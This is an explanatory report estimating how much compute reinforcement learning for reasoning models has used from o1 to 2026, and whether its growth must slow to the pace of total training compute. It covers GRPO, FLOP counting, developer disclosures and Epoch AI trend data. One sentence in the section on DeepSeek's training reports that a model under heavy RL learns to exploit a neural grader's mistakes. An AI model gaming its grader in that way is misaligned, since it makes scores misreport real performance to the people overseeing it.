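# Can reinforcement-learning compute for reasoning models keep growing faster than total training compute?

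## Reasoning models, their two stages of training, and how compute is counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Both stages use compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform.

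OpenAI has said that o3, its second major reasoning model, took ten times as much compute to train as o1, which came out four months earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, asked what would happen if compute for the RL stage kept growing tenfold every three to five months. Compute for the largest training runs, counting both stages, was growing roughly fourfold a year.

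RL compute cannot grow faster than total training compute indefinitely, because it is part of the total. Suppose RL takes 1% of a training run and grows tenfold every four months, while the whole run grows fourfold a year. RL would take about 6% of the run after four months, about 40% after eight, and an impossible 250% after twelve. At some point between the eighth and twelfth months, referred to here as convergence, RL growth would have to slow to the pace of the whole run, unless the whole run began to grow faster. Most of the big developers do not publish the numbers needed to tell how near they were to convergence in 2025, or whether they have passed it since, so it matters how outsiders estimate those numbers.

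### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model predicts the next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to make the actual next token more probable.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, discloses far more about its training than most of its rivals. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months, or 2.664 million chip-hours. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to solve problems for a reward. Developers have long followed pretraining with fine-tuning on example answers and light RL to improve the model's manner.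 For V3, that work took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the pretraining total.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The RL that turns a base model into a reasoning model is a much heavier affair. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the company applied it to the V3 base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One training step goes like this:

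1. The software draws 32 questions from the training set.
2. The current model writes 16 complete attempts at each question, so 512 rollouts in all. It picks its tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
3. A program scores every rollout. In maths, a final answer that matches the reference earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. For code, the program runs the solution against test cases. A second reward covers format, mainly whether the reasoning sits inside the designated tags.
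4. GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same question and adjusts the weights.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage. For a rollout with reward r,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the 16 rewards for that question. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right it gets +3.87, so a rare success pulls harder. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, no rollout is better than the average and the question teaches the model nothing.

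The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Its objective uses the ratio of a rollout's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. GRPO clips that ratio so that very large changes in a single update don't improve the objective further. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

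The method depends on reliable scoring. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use neural networks to grade the reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model under heavy RL learns to exploit a neural grader's mistakes.

The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, and does not directly favour longer responses. But attempts that work step by step, try a second route when the first fails and check their result are right more often, so the updates make such attempts more likely. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

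DeepSeek overstates slightly when it credits the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that step. Use of the word "wait" also rose most sharply in that stretch of training.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A language model spends most of its compute multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of parameters, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Running the model forward over one token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

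Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. For every table this takes two more multiplications of the same size: one gives the gradient for the parameters, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. That is another 4 FLOP. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from this the standard rule:

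training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Generating a token without training on it takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. This rule leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. That part grows with the length of the text and, in a large model of conventional design, equals all the other compute at around 64,000 tokens.

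DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Only the 37 billion parameters active for any one token count toward compute, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Ege Erdil of Epoch AI rounds to 3 × 10^24.

The chip-hours provide a check. Erdil puts an H800's peak speed at 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 2.664 million hours at full speed would give about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek got roughly 23% of that, a fraction called the utilisation. Utilisation is the weak point of any estimate that starts from hardware. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail.

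### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

A rollout token used in one update takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter: 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. A token in a rollout that the developer discards takes only 2. Developers do discard rollouts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends filtering out groups of rollouts that all earned the same score, since those carry no signal. A compute estimate based on the number of tokens generated, without knowing how many were kept, could therefore be wrong by up to a factor of four.

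Length is a second unknown. Rollouts get longer as training proceeds, and the average is often something an outsider has to read off a chart. Long text also upsets the 2-FLOP rule. V3's attention design saves memory at the price of extra arithmetic during generation, and at the lengths R1-Zero was writing, Erdil charges 4 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token. (He does not charge for a second forward pass during training, so his total also comes to 8.)

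Utilisation is also much worse in RL. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the weights and a stored record of all the previous tokens from memory. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that memory fetches dominate the attention part of this work, leaving the arithmetic units waiting. Chips also wait while graders run code, and while the generating and training halves of the system catch up with each other.

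Nobody outside the labs has a firm figure for utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

Number precision can change a compute estimate by a further factor of two. Chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, and RL systems may use both. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100 chip-hours, generating text in 8-bit and updating weights in 16-bit. At 30% utilisation, that is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP counted at the chips' 16-bit speed, or 3 × 10^23 at their 8-bit speed. Epoch AI used the 16-bit figure. Its database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

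Estimates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero show how far off the result can be. When Erdil made his estimate in early 2025, DeepSeek had not published how many rollouts went into each step, so he borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. Over 8,000 steps, at an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, that makes 2 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the pretraining compute. He named the batch size as his biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek has since published settings in *DeepSeek-R1* that give 512 rollouts a step, 128 times fewer than he assumed. With those settings, the full 10,400 steps and the same average length, the total falls to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the pretraining compute.

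DeepSeek also reports 101,000 H800 hours for the run, which is 3.8% of the pretraining hours. The two figures are consistent only if the chips ran at around 1% of their peak speed, or if the average rollout was much longer than 4,000 tokens. Either way, RL's share of the model's training is about 4% in chip-hours and probably under 1% in FLOP. Growth in RL compute must eventually converge with growth in total training compute by either measure, but it reaches that limit much sooner in chip-hours.

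### Final runs, R&D and inference

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI excludes the experimental or "derisking" runs that come before it. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of $5.6 million for V3 also leaves out earlier research and experiments.

R&D compute covers all of that, and it is much larger. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their finances, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The gap between final-run compute and R&D compute matters for the question of convergence because a developer that spends a tenth of its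 R&D compute on final runs can enlarge them considerably by giving up experiments, without renting more chips.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between R&D and inference, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. Anthropic's IPO filing suggests a larger R&D share than OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use of its models.

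The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Generating a rollout is the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but it counts as training. Similarly, an Anthropic engineer's use of Claude is counted as R&D even though it is technically inference.

### Logarithmic scales and log-linear improvement

Quantities that grow this fast need a chart with a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP is the same size as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Growing tenfold every four months adds three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, compared with 0.6 for growing fourfold a year.

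Improvement is called log-linear when a model's score rises in a straight line against compute on such an axis:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 10 points, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP adds 10 points, and so does going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step uses a thousand times as much additional compute.

OpenAI has shown curves of roughly this shape for o1 and o3 on the AIME, and Epoch AI sees similar curves in DeepSeek's results. OpenAI's presenters did not explain what the compute axis on the o3 chart measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was RL compute alone, because the weakest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with roughly a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be implausible if the axis showed all the compute used to train the model.

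A straight-line trend also cannot continue indefinitely when the score has a maximum. Khatri and colleagues got more stable fits from an S-shaped curve, in which the share of problems solved rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens at a ceiling that depends on the training method and can be well below a perfect score. The middle of that curve is roughly log-linear, and a developer with results only from that part cannot tell how much of it is left.

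## How much compute has gone into reinforcement learning, from o1 to 2026

The case for convergence depends on both how fast RL compute is growing, tenfold every three to five months, and how much compute RL already uses. Growing RL tenfold from 0.1% of a training run barely increases the run's total compute, but growing it tenfold from 30% nearly quadruples the total. OpenAI and xAI have published only ratios between their own models, while the developers who publish absolute figures have mostly worked at a much smaller scale.

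### The jump from o1 to o3

OpenAI showed the chart behind the growth rate in April 2025, during the livestream that launched o3. It plots accuracy on the AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The o1 points span three orders of magnitude and the o3 points extend the line by one more, so the finished o3 is at ten times the compute of the finished o1. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, treats the o1 points as stages in that model's training. On that reading, only the last of the chart's four orders of magnitude is growth from o1 to o3.

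The compute axis probably measures RL compute alone, because the earliest o1 point scored too well for a model with so little total compute. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model of 2024, between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If o3's total was around 5 × 10^25, the earliest o1 point, at a ten-thousandth of that, would have used 5 × 10^21, or about 0.15% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Yet it scored about 25% on the AIME, while V3's fully pretrained base model scored 15.6%. Epoch AI adds that if the axis covered all training compute, OpenAI must have trained a whole series of o1 models on top of drastically incomplete pretraining, which would be strange.

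The tenfold figure is probably a real ratio of RL compute, but it is much weaker evidence for a growth rate, mainly because the dates are uncertain. The four months run from the full release of o1 in December 2024 to the release of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI first announced o1 in September 2024, seven months before it released o3, and had already announced o3 by January 2025. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company did the training. Tenfold growth in four months is a thousandfold a year, while tenfold in seven months is about fiftyfold a year. Both rates are far above the growth of total training compute, but the difference between them matters a good deal when estimating the date of convergence.

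One interval also can't show that growth was steady. OpenAI had good reason to make a big jump then, because RL still used so little compute. As Ord illustrates, if o1's RL brought its total compute to 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's brought the total to 1.1 times, then a tenfold increase in RL compute added only about 9% to the total. A company will make an increase like that once or twice whatever the long-run trend.

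Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models. OpenAI's September 2024 chart for o1 had no numbers on the compute axis. A later version included them, but only as multiples of the starting point.

### What the open developers disclosed

For an absolute level, the place to start is with developers who published enough detail for someone to do the multiplication.

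Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is at the bottom of the range for RL compute. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts in total. Epoch AI estimated the average rollout at 10,000 tokens, the visual midpoint of a chart in Microsoft's report, which gives 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on these tokens took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Including generation raises the total to 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

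Llama-Nemotron Ultra used several thousand times more RL compute. Its RL took 140,000 H100 chip-hours, or roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 16-bit speed. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so RL added only about 0.4% to that.

Both models score well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI rates Nemotron Ultra as comparable to o1. But their RL compute is little evidence of how much o1 used. Before any RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did the same with reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of the RL that made these models good reasoners was therefore done by DeepSeek and OpenAI, and isn't counted in Nvidia's or Microsoft's compute. OpenAI had no outside reasoning model to learn from when it trained o1.

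DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better comparison because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. Published estimates also disagree most for this model. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that its RL used about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining, while DeepSeek's own chip-hours give 3.8%. Khatri and colleagues call their 3.75% figure a share of pretraining compute, but it is the same comparison of chip-hours, with the RL run rounded to 100,000 chip-hours.

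DeepSeek's run can't have used the 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Erdil estimated. An H800 performs at most 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the run's 101,000 GPU-hours could have provided at most 5.5 × 10^23.

Erdil's estimate amounts to roughly 490,000 chip-hours, about five times the true figure of 101,000, because he made two mistakes that partly cancelled. The batch size he borrowed put his FLOP count about a hundred times above what DeepSeek's settings imply. He also assumed that the chips would be about as busy as in pretraining, at around 23% of peak, and regarded 5% as unrealistically low, when the real rate may have been nearer 1%.

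The FLOP total is still uncertain, but the plausible range has narrowed to between 6 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22, which is under 1% of pretraining compute. Denain and Wu's main assumption for RL utilisation starts at 5%, and at that rate the run would have used 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Rollouts would then need to average about 17,000 tokens, four times the length Erdil read off DeepSeek's chart. At 20% utilisation they would need to average about 70,000 tokens, which is longer than DeepSeek allowed.

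According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, then trained the released R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. Creating data for fine-tuning took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours costs $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, compared with about $5.3 million for pretraining V3 at the same price.

DeepSeek's $294,000 fits the one hint from inside a leading American laboratory. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that every company was still spending little on the RL stage. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to scale the stage up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He didn't tie these amounts to any model, and he was presumably guessing at competitors'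 spending based on Anthropic's own data.

Epoch AI converts the larger sums into compute using the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which was around $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy on the order of 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that RL uses chips as efficiently as pretraining does, but judging by R1-Zero, RL may be many times less efficient.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the RL compute of o1 and o3 was below the compute frontier, then somewhat above 10^26 FLOP, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. It had two examples of RL runs above 10^23 FLOP, R1 and Nemotron Ultra, but R1's estimate has since fallen below that level. Epoch AI thinks the model behind o1 may have been larger than DeepSeek's because o1 cost $60 per million output tokens and R1 cost $2.20, although Erdil attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.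 A reasonable guess is that o1's RL used between 10^22 FLOP, the figure for R1-Zero, and about 10^24 FLOP, and that o3's used ten times as much as o1's. For most of that range, RL would have been a few per cent of o3's training compute or less.

### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

In July 2025, xAI became the first frontier developer to claim that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A bar chart in its Grok 4 launch presentation shows equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, with Grok 4's RL compute about as large as its pretraining compute. Taken literally, the chart means that RL made up about half of Grok 4's combined pretraining and RL compute.

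The statements xAI's staff made around the launch are harder to reconcile. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, quotes Elon Musk saying that the company increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the chart is right, the second increase can't be in total training compute, because Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and an equal amount of RL, which at most doubles the total. The increase could be in RL alone, and Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said Grok 4 took ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Grok 3's RL compute would then have been about a tenth of its pretraining compute.

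xAI had enough hardware to do it. Grok 3 trained on at most 100,000 H100 chips, and xAI had since expanded its Colossus data centre to 200,000. If pretraining took 100,000 chips about three months, 200,000 chips could match the chip time in six or seven weeks, and about five months passed between the two launches.

Equal chip time doesn't mean equal FLOP, however, and a company comparing its own workloads is most likely to count the hours its chips were busy. One way to convert chip time to FLOP is to use token prices. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens for Grok 4 and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input uses chips much as pretraining does, and writing output uses them much as generating rollouts does, so the prices suggest that an hour of RL performs about a fifth of the arithmetic of an hour of pretraining. With equal chip time, pretraining at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then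 imply about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, or 17% of the combined total. The midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges imply that RL does about half as much arithmetic per hour as pretraining, which gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of RL, or 33% of the total.

The chart can be trusted somewhat on the direction of the trend and on xAI having spent a great deal of chip time on RL. It is less reliable as a measurement, because it was a launch slide with an ambiguous layout from a company with an interest in looking ahead of its rivals. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said at the same event that the company's chips had allowed ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used. He had no way of knowing that, since no rival had published a figure.

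Even on the lower estimate, Grok 4's RL used a few thousand times as many FLOP as R1-Zero's had six months earlier. That ratio is a poor basis for a growth rate because most of it reflects the difference between the two companies, which had very different amounts of hardware.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and gave no compute figures. Epoch AI's median estimate of its total training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with RL using anywhere from 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. RL would then be 9% to 67% of the total, or about 4.5 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the median. This range is too wide to show whether OpenAI had reached parity between RL and pretraining compute.

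Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI chose a smaller base model for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and focused on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Before reasoning models, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a GPT-4.5 budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new post-training methods, the same $2 million could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining. In that example, post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% while spending on it stays the same. A rising RL share can therefore come from a smaller base model or from more RL, and the share alone doesn't show which.

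Ord instead estimated OpenAI's RL compute from model performance. On two benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. o3 had the same advantage over o1, so he infers that GPT-5 had about ten times the RL compute of o3. This inference is shaky because better data, a new base model or a better algorithm would also save tokens. Ord also estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold. That total seems to include the thousandfold range of the o1 points, in which case much of it is the increase during one model's RL training rather than growth between models. Without figures from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, he judged at the time that they had not quite reached parity but were probably not far off.

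### Disclosures in 2026

The clearest claim that RL has overtaken pretraining came from outside the big laboratories. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 1.5. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL twentyfold over Composer 1, released a few months earlier, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training the new version took more compute than pretraining the base model.

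Cursor gave neither number and did not say whether it was counting FLOP or chip-hours. But the statement is unusually direct, and its comparison includes the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, Composer 1 used at least about 5% as much compute for RL as its base model used for pretraining.

Cursor switched to a much larger base for its next models, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor first continued pretraining on mostly code, then ran RL on software tasks in copies of its own product. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, though compute need not have grown in proportion. On the product page, Cursor says 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL".

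The 85% includes continued pretraining, so the RL share is lower by an unknown amount. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so pretraining it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3. If this is the other 15%, Cursor added about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be large by 2025 standards, comparable to the middle of the range for GPT-5's RL. This rough estimate depends on a guess about Moonshot's token count and on Cursor having measured compute in FLOP.

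A few smaller projects published more detailed accounts. *Thomson* (2026) estimates the compute used to train Thomson 1, an August 2026 model, with the hardware formula from the EU's guidelines for general-purpose AI, which multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. The first RL stage used 208 chips for 64 hours at an assumed 35% utilisation, which comes to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Another 32 chips ran language models that graded the rollouts, adding 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is at least as large as R1-Zero's but took about a seventh of the chip-hours. Newer chips explain some of this difference, and the assumed utilisation explains much of the rest. The team took the 35% from training a smaller version of the model, where utilisation varied by 16.5 percentage points either way. At 10% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

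Two other 2026 projects took an existing base model and reported chip-hours for the training they added. For an Indian-language model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 hours of RL, about 35,000 of continued pretraining and 17,000 of supervised fine-tuning, so RL was 1.4% of the added training. For a pair of Cantonese models, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 hours for the main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training together, so RL was about 84%. The Cantonese team also spent 775 hours on failed RL attempts, nearly half as many as on the successful runs, and most estimates of RL compute leave out such failures. Neither project counts the pretraining of the original base model. RL's share therefore depends on the training recipe, even between teams doing similar work in the same autumn, though these models are too small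 to indicate the share at the frontier.

DeepSeek's disclosures did the most to pin down the early figures, but the company has since made the RL compute of its own models harder to estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company dropped the RL stage in which one model trained on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek now uses RL to train separate specialist models, each in its own domain, and then combines their skills through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and training pushes its choice of tokens towards a teacher's. An outsider would have to add up the RL runs of all the specialists and decide whether to count the distillation. Under the usual definition, distillation isn't RL, because the model learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of a score. But the model still generates text and learns from it, as in RL, and this can use the same chips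 in much the same way.

For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used standard algorithms and attributed essentially all of the improvement to better tasks and environments, which it built with automated pipelines. The compute spent creating problems for RL falls outside the final training run, so it isn't counted in RL's share of training compute.

### How well the growth rate holds up

Besides o1 to o3, developers have given figures for two other jumps in RL compute. xAI's tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 took about five months, equivalent to about 250-fold a year. Cursor's twentyfold increase took a few months. GPT-5, released four months after o3, would be a fourth case if Ord's inference is right. RL compute therefore grew roughly tenfold every few months across several product generations in 2025 and early 2026. In September 2025, Epoch AI also cited an estimate of tenfold growth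 every four months, and noted that the time needed to build RL environments probably kept it from being faster.

These jumps may not represent a trend, because companies are more likely to announce a tenfold increase in RL compute than a 40% one, and because each jump began from a low base. RL compute was perhaps 1% of pretraining compute for o1, about 10% for Grok 3, and 5% or a little more for Composer 1. There is no public example of a developer multiplying RL compute by ten when RL was already a large part of the run.

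The fall in the price of RL at a fixed scale is better documented. R1-Zero, a flagship model at the start of 2025, took 101,000 chip-hours. Later that year, in work done at Meta, Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 chip-hours on newer Nvidia chips for a single experimental RL run with a model of only 8 billion parameters. The whole study took more than 400,000.

The table sets out the estimates, with the RL share as a fraction of total training compute wherever the pretraining figure is available.

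| Model | Date | RL compute | RL share | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Perhaps 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Unknown | Guess from comparable models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 101,000 H800 hours; 6 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 4% of chip-hours; under 1% of FLOP | Good: developer's hours and settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Early 2025 | 140,000 H100 hours; about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | About 0.4% | Good on hours, fair on FLOP |
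| Phi-4-reasoning | Early 2025 | About 5 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Fair: settings known, length read off a chart |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Ten times o1 | Unknown | Launch chart, ratio only |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Ten times Grok 3; perhaps 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 50% of chip-hours; perhaps 17–33% of FLOP | Weak: launch slide |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | About 4.5 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 9–67% | Outside estimate, very wide |
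| Composer 1.5 | Feb 2026 | Twenty times Composer 1 | Over 50%, if post-training was nearly all RL | Developer's statement, no units |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Unknown | Below 85% | Developer's statement; includes continued pretraining |
| Thomson 1 | Aug 2026 | About 4 × 10^22 FLOP for the first RL stage | Unknown | Good on hours, fair on FLOP |

The biggest gap in the evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no RL compute figure, in FLOP or chip-hours, for any of their models. OpenAI has given the ratio between o1 and o3, Anthropic has offered only Amodei's remark about unnamed runs, and Google has not offered even that much. xAI showed its Grok 4 chart but has disclosed less since. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Park (2026) reports that the merged business, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 that July without a model card, the document that normally describes how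 a model was trained and tested.

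## How fast total training compute grows, and how firm a ceiling it is

The argument for convergence also depends on total training compute growing about fourfold a year, much more slowly than RL compute. The evidence for that rate is good up to mid-2025. But the rate is an average over many developers, and a single company can exceed it for a year or two if it is willing to give up something else.

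### How Epoch AI measures the trend

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of as many notable models as it can, keeps those that were among the five largest at release, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The trend therefore describes a group of very large runs, and the largest run at any moment can be well above or below the trend line.

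Epoch AI explained the method most fully in 2024, using the ten largest models at each date up to May of that year. It found that their training compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010. But growth slowed around 2018, and 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) fits the later period better, so "fourfold" and "fivefold" are both fair summaries.

The estimate of 4.2-fold annual growth excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used far more compute than other systems of their time. Both learned by RL, and most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate of growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. The training compute of language models grew much faster than the frontier's until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Growth then slowed to about fivefold a year.

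A simple check on fourfold annual growth is to extrapolate from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in May 2020. At that rate, GPT-4 would have taken 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra 4 × 10^25 that December. Epoch AI estimates they took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, continues the trend at a little over fourfold a year.

Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. To find undisclosed training runs above 10^25 FLOP, it searches leaderboards for models that score as well as models known to have used that much compute. This works while high scores go with high compute, but less well once a developer can reach the same scores with a smaller base model and a lot of RL.

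Convergence happens at nearly the same time whether total training compute grows fourfold or sixfold a year. In the earlier example, RL compute starts at 1% of a run and grows tenfold every four months. It would take up the whole run after about ten months if the run grew fourfold a year, and less than a month later if the run grew sixfold. The rate matters much more afterwards, when RL compute can grow only as fast as the run does. Over two years, fourfold annual growth gives 16 times as much compute, and sixfold gives 36 times.

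### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI also estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6-fold, below the 4.2-fold calculated directly from compute estimates, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

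Utilisation may also have improved, by perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but figures were available for only 22 models. RL probably lowers utilisation, so a developer's total FLOP will grow more slowly than its chip-hours if it moves chip time into RL.

Longer runs can't contribute forever. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it starts early it gets more months of training, but with today's algorithms and chips. If it waits, it gets fewer months with better ones. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. A month of training then becomes more valuable at a combined rate of about fourfold a year, and the best length for the run is

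1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

which matches Epoch AI's median. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year. At sixfold the same formula gives less than six months. So if AI tools speed up research on algorithms, the longest sensible run gets shorter, and this part of the ceiling comes down.

On the current trend, frontier training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in total training compute would have to come from chips alone. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer, total training compute would therefore grow at roughly half its present rate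 unless developers added chips faster.

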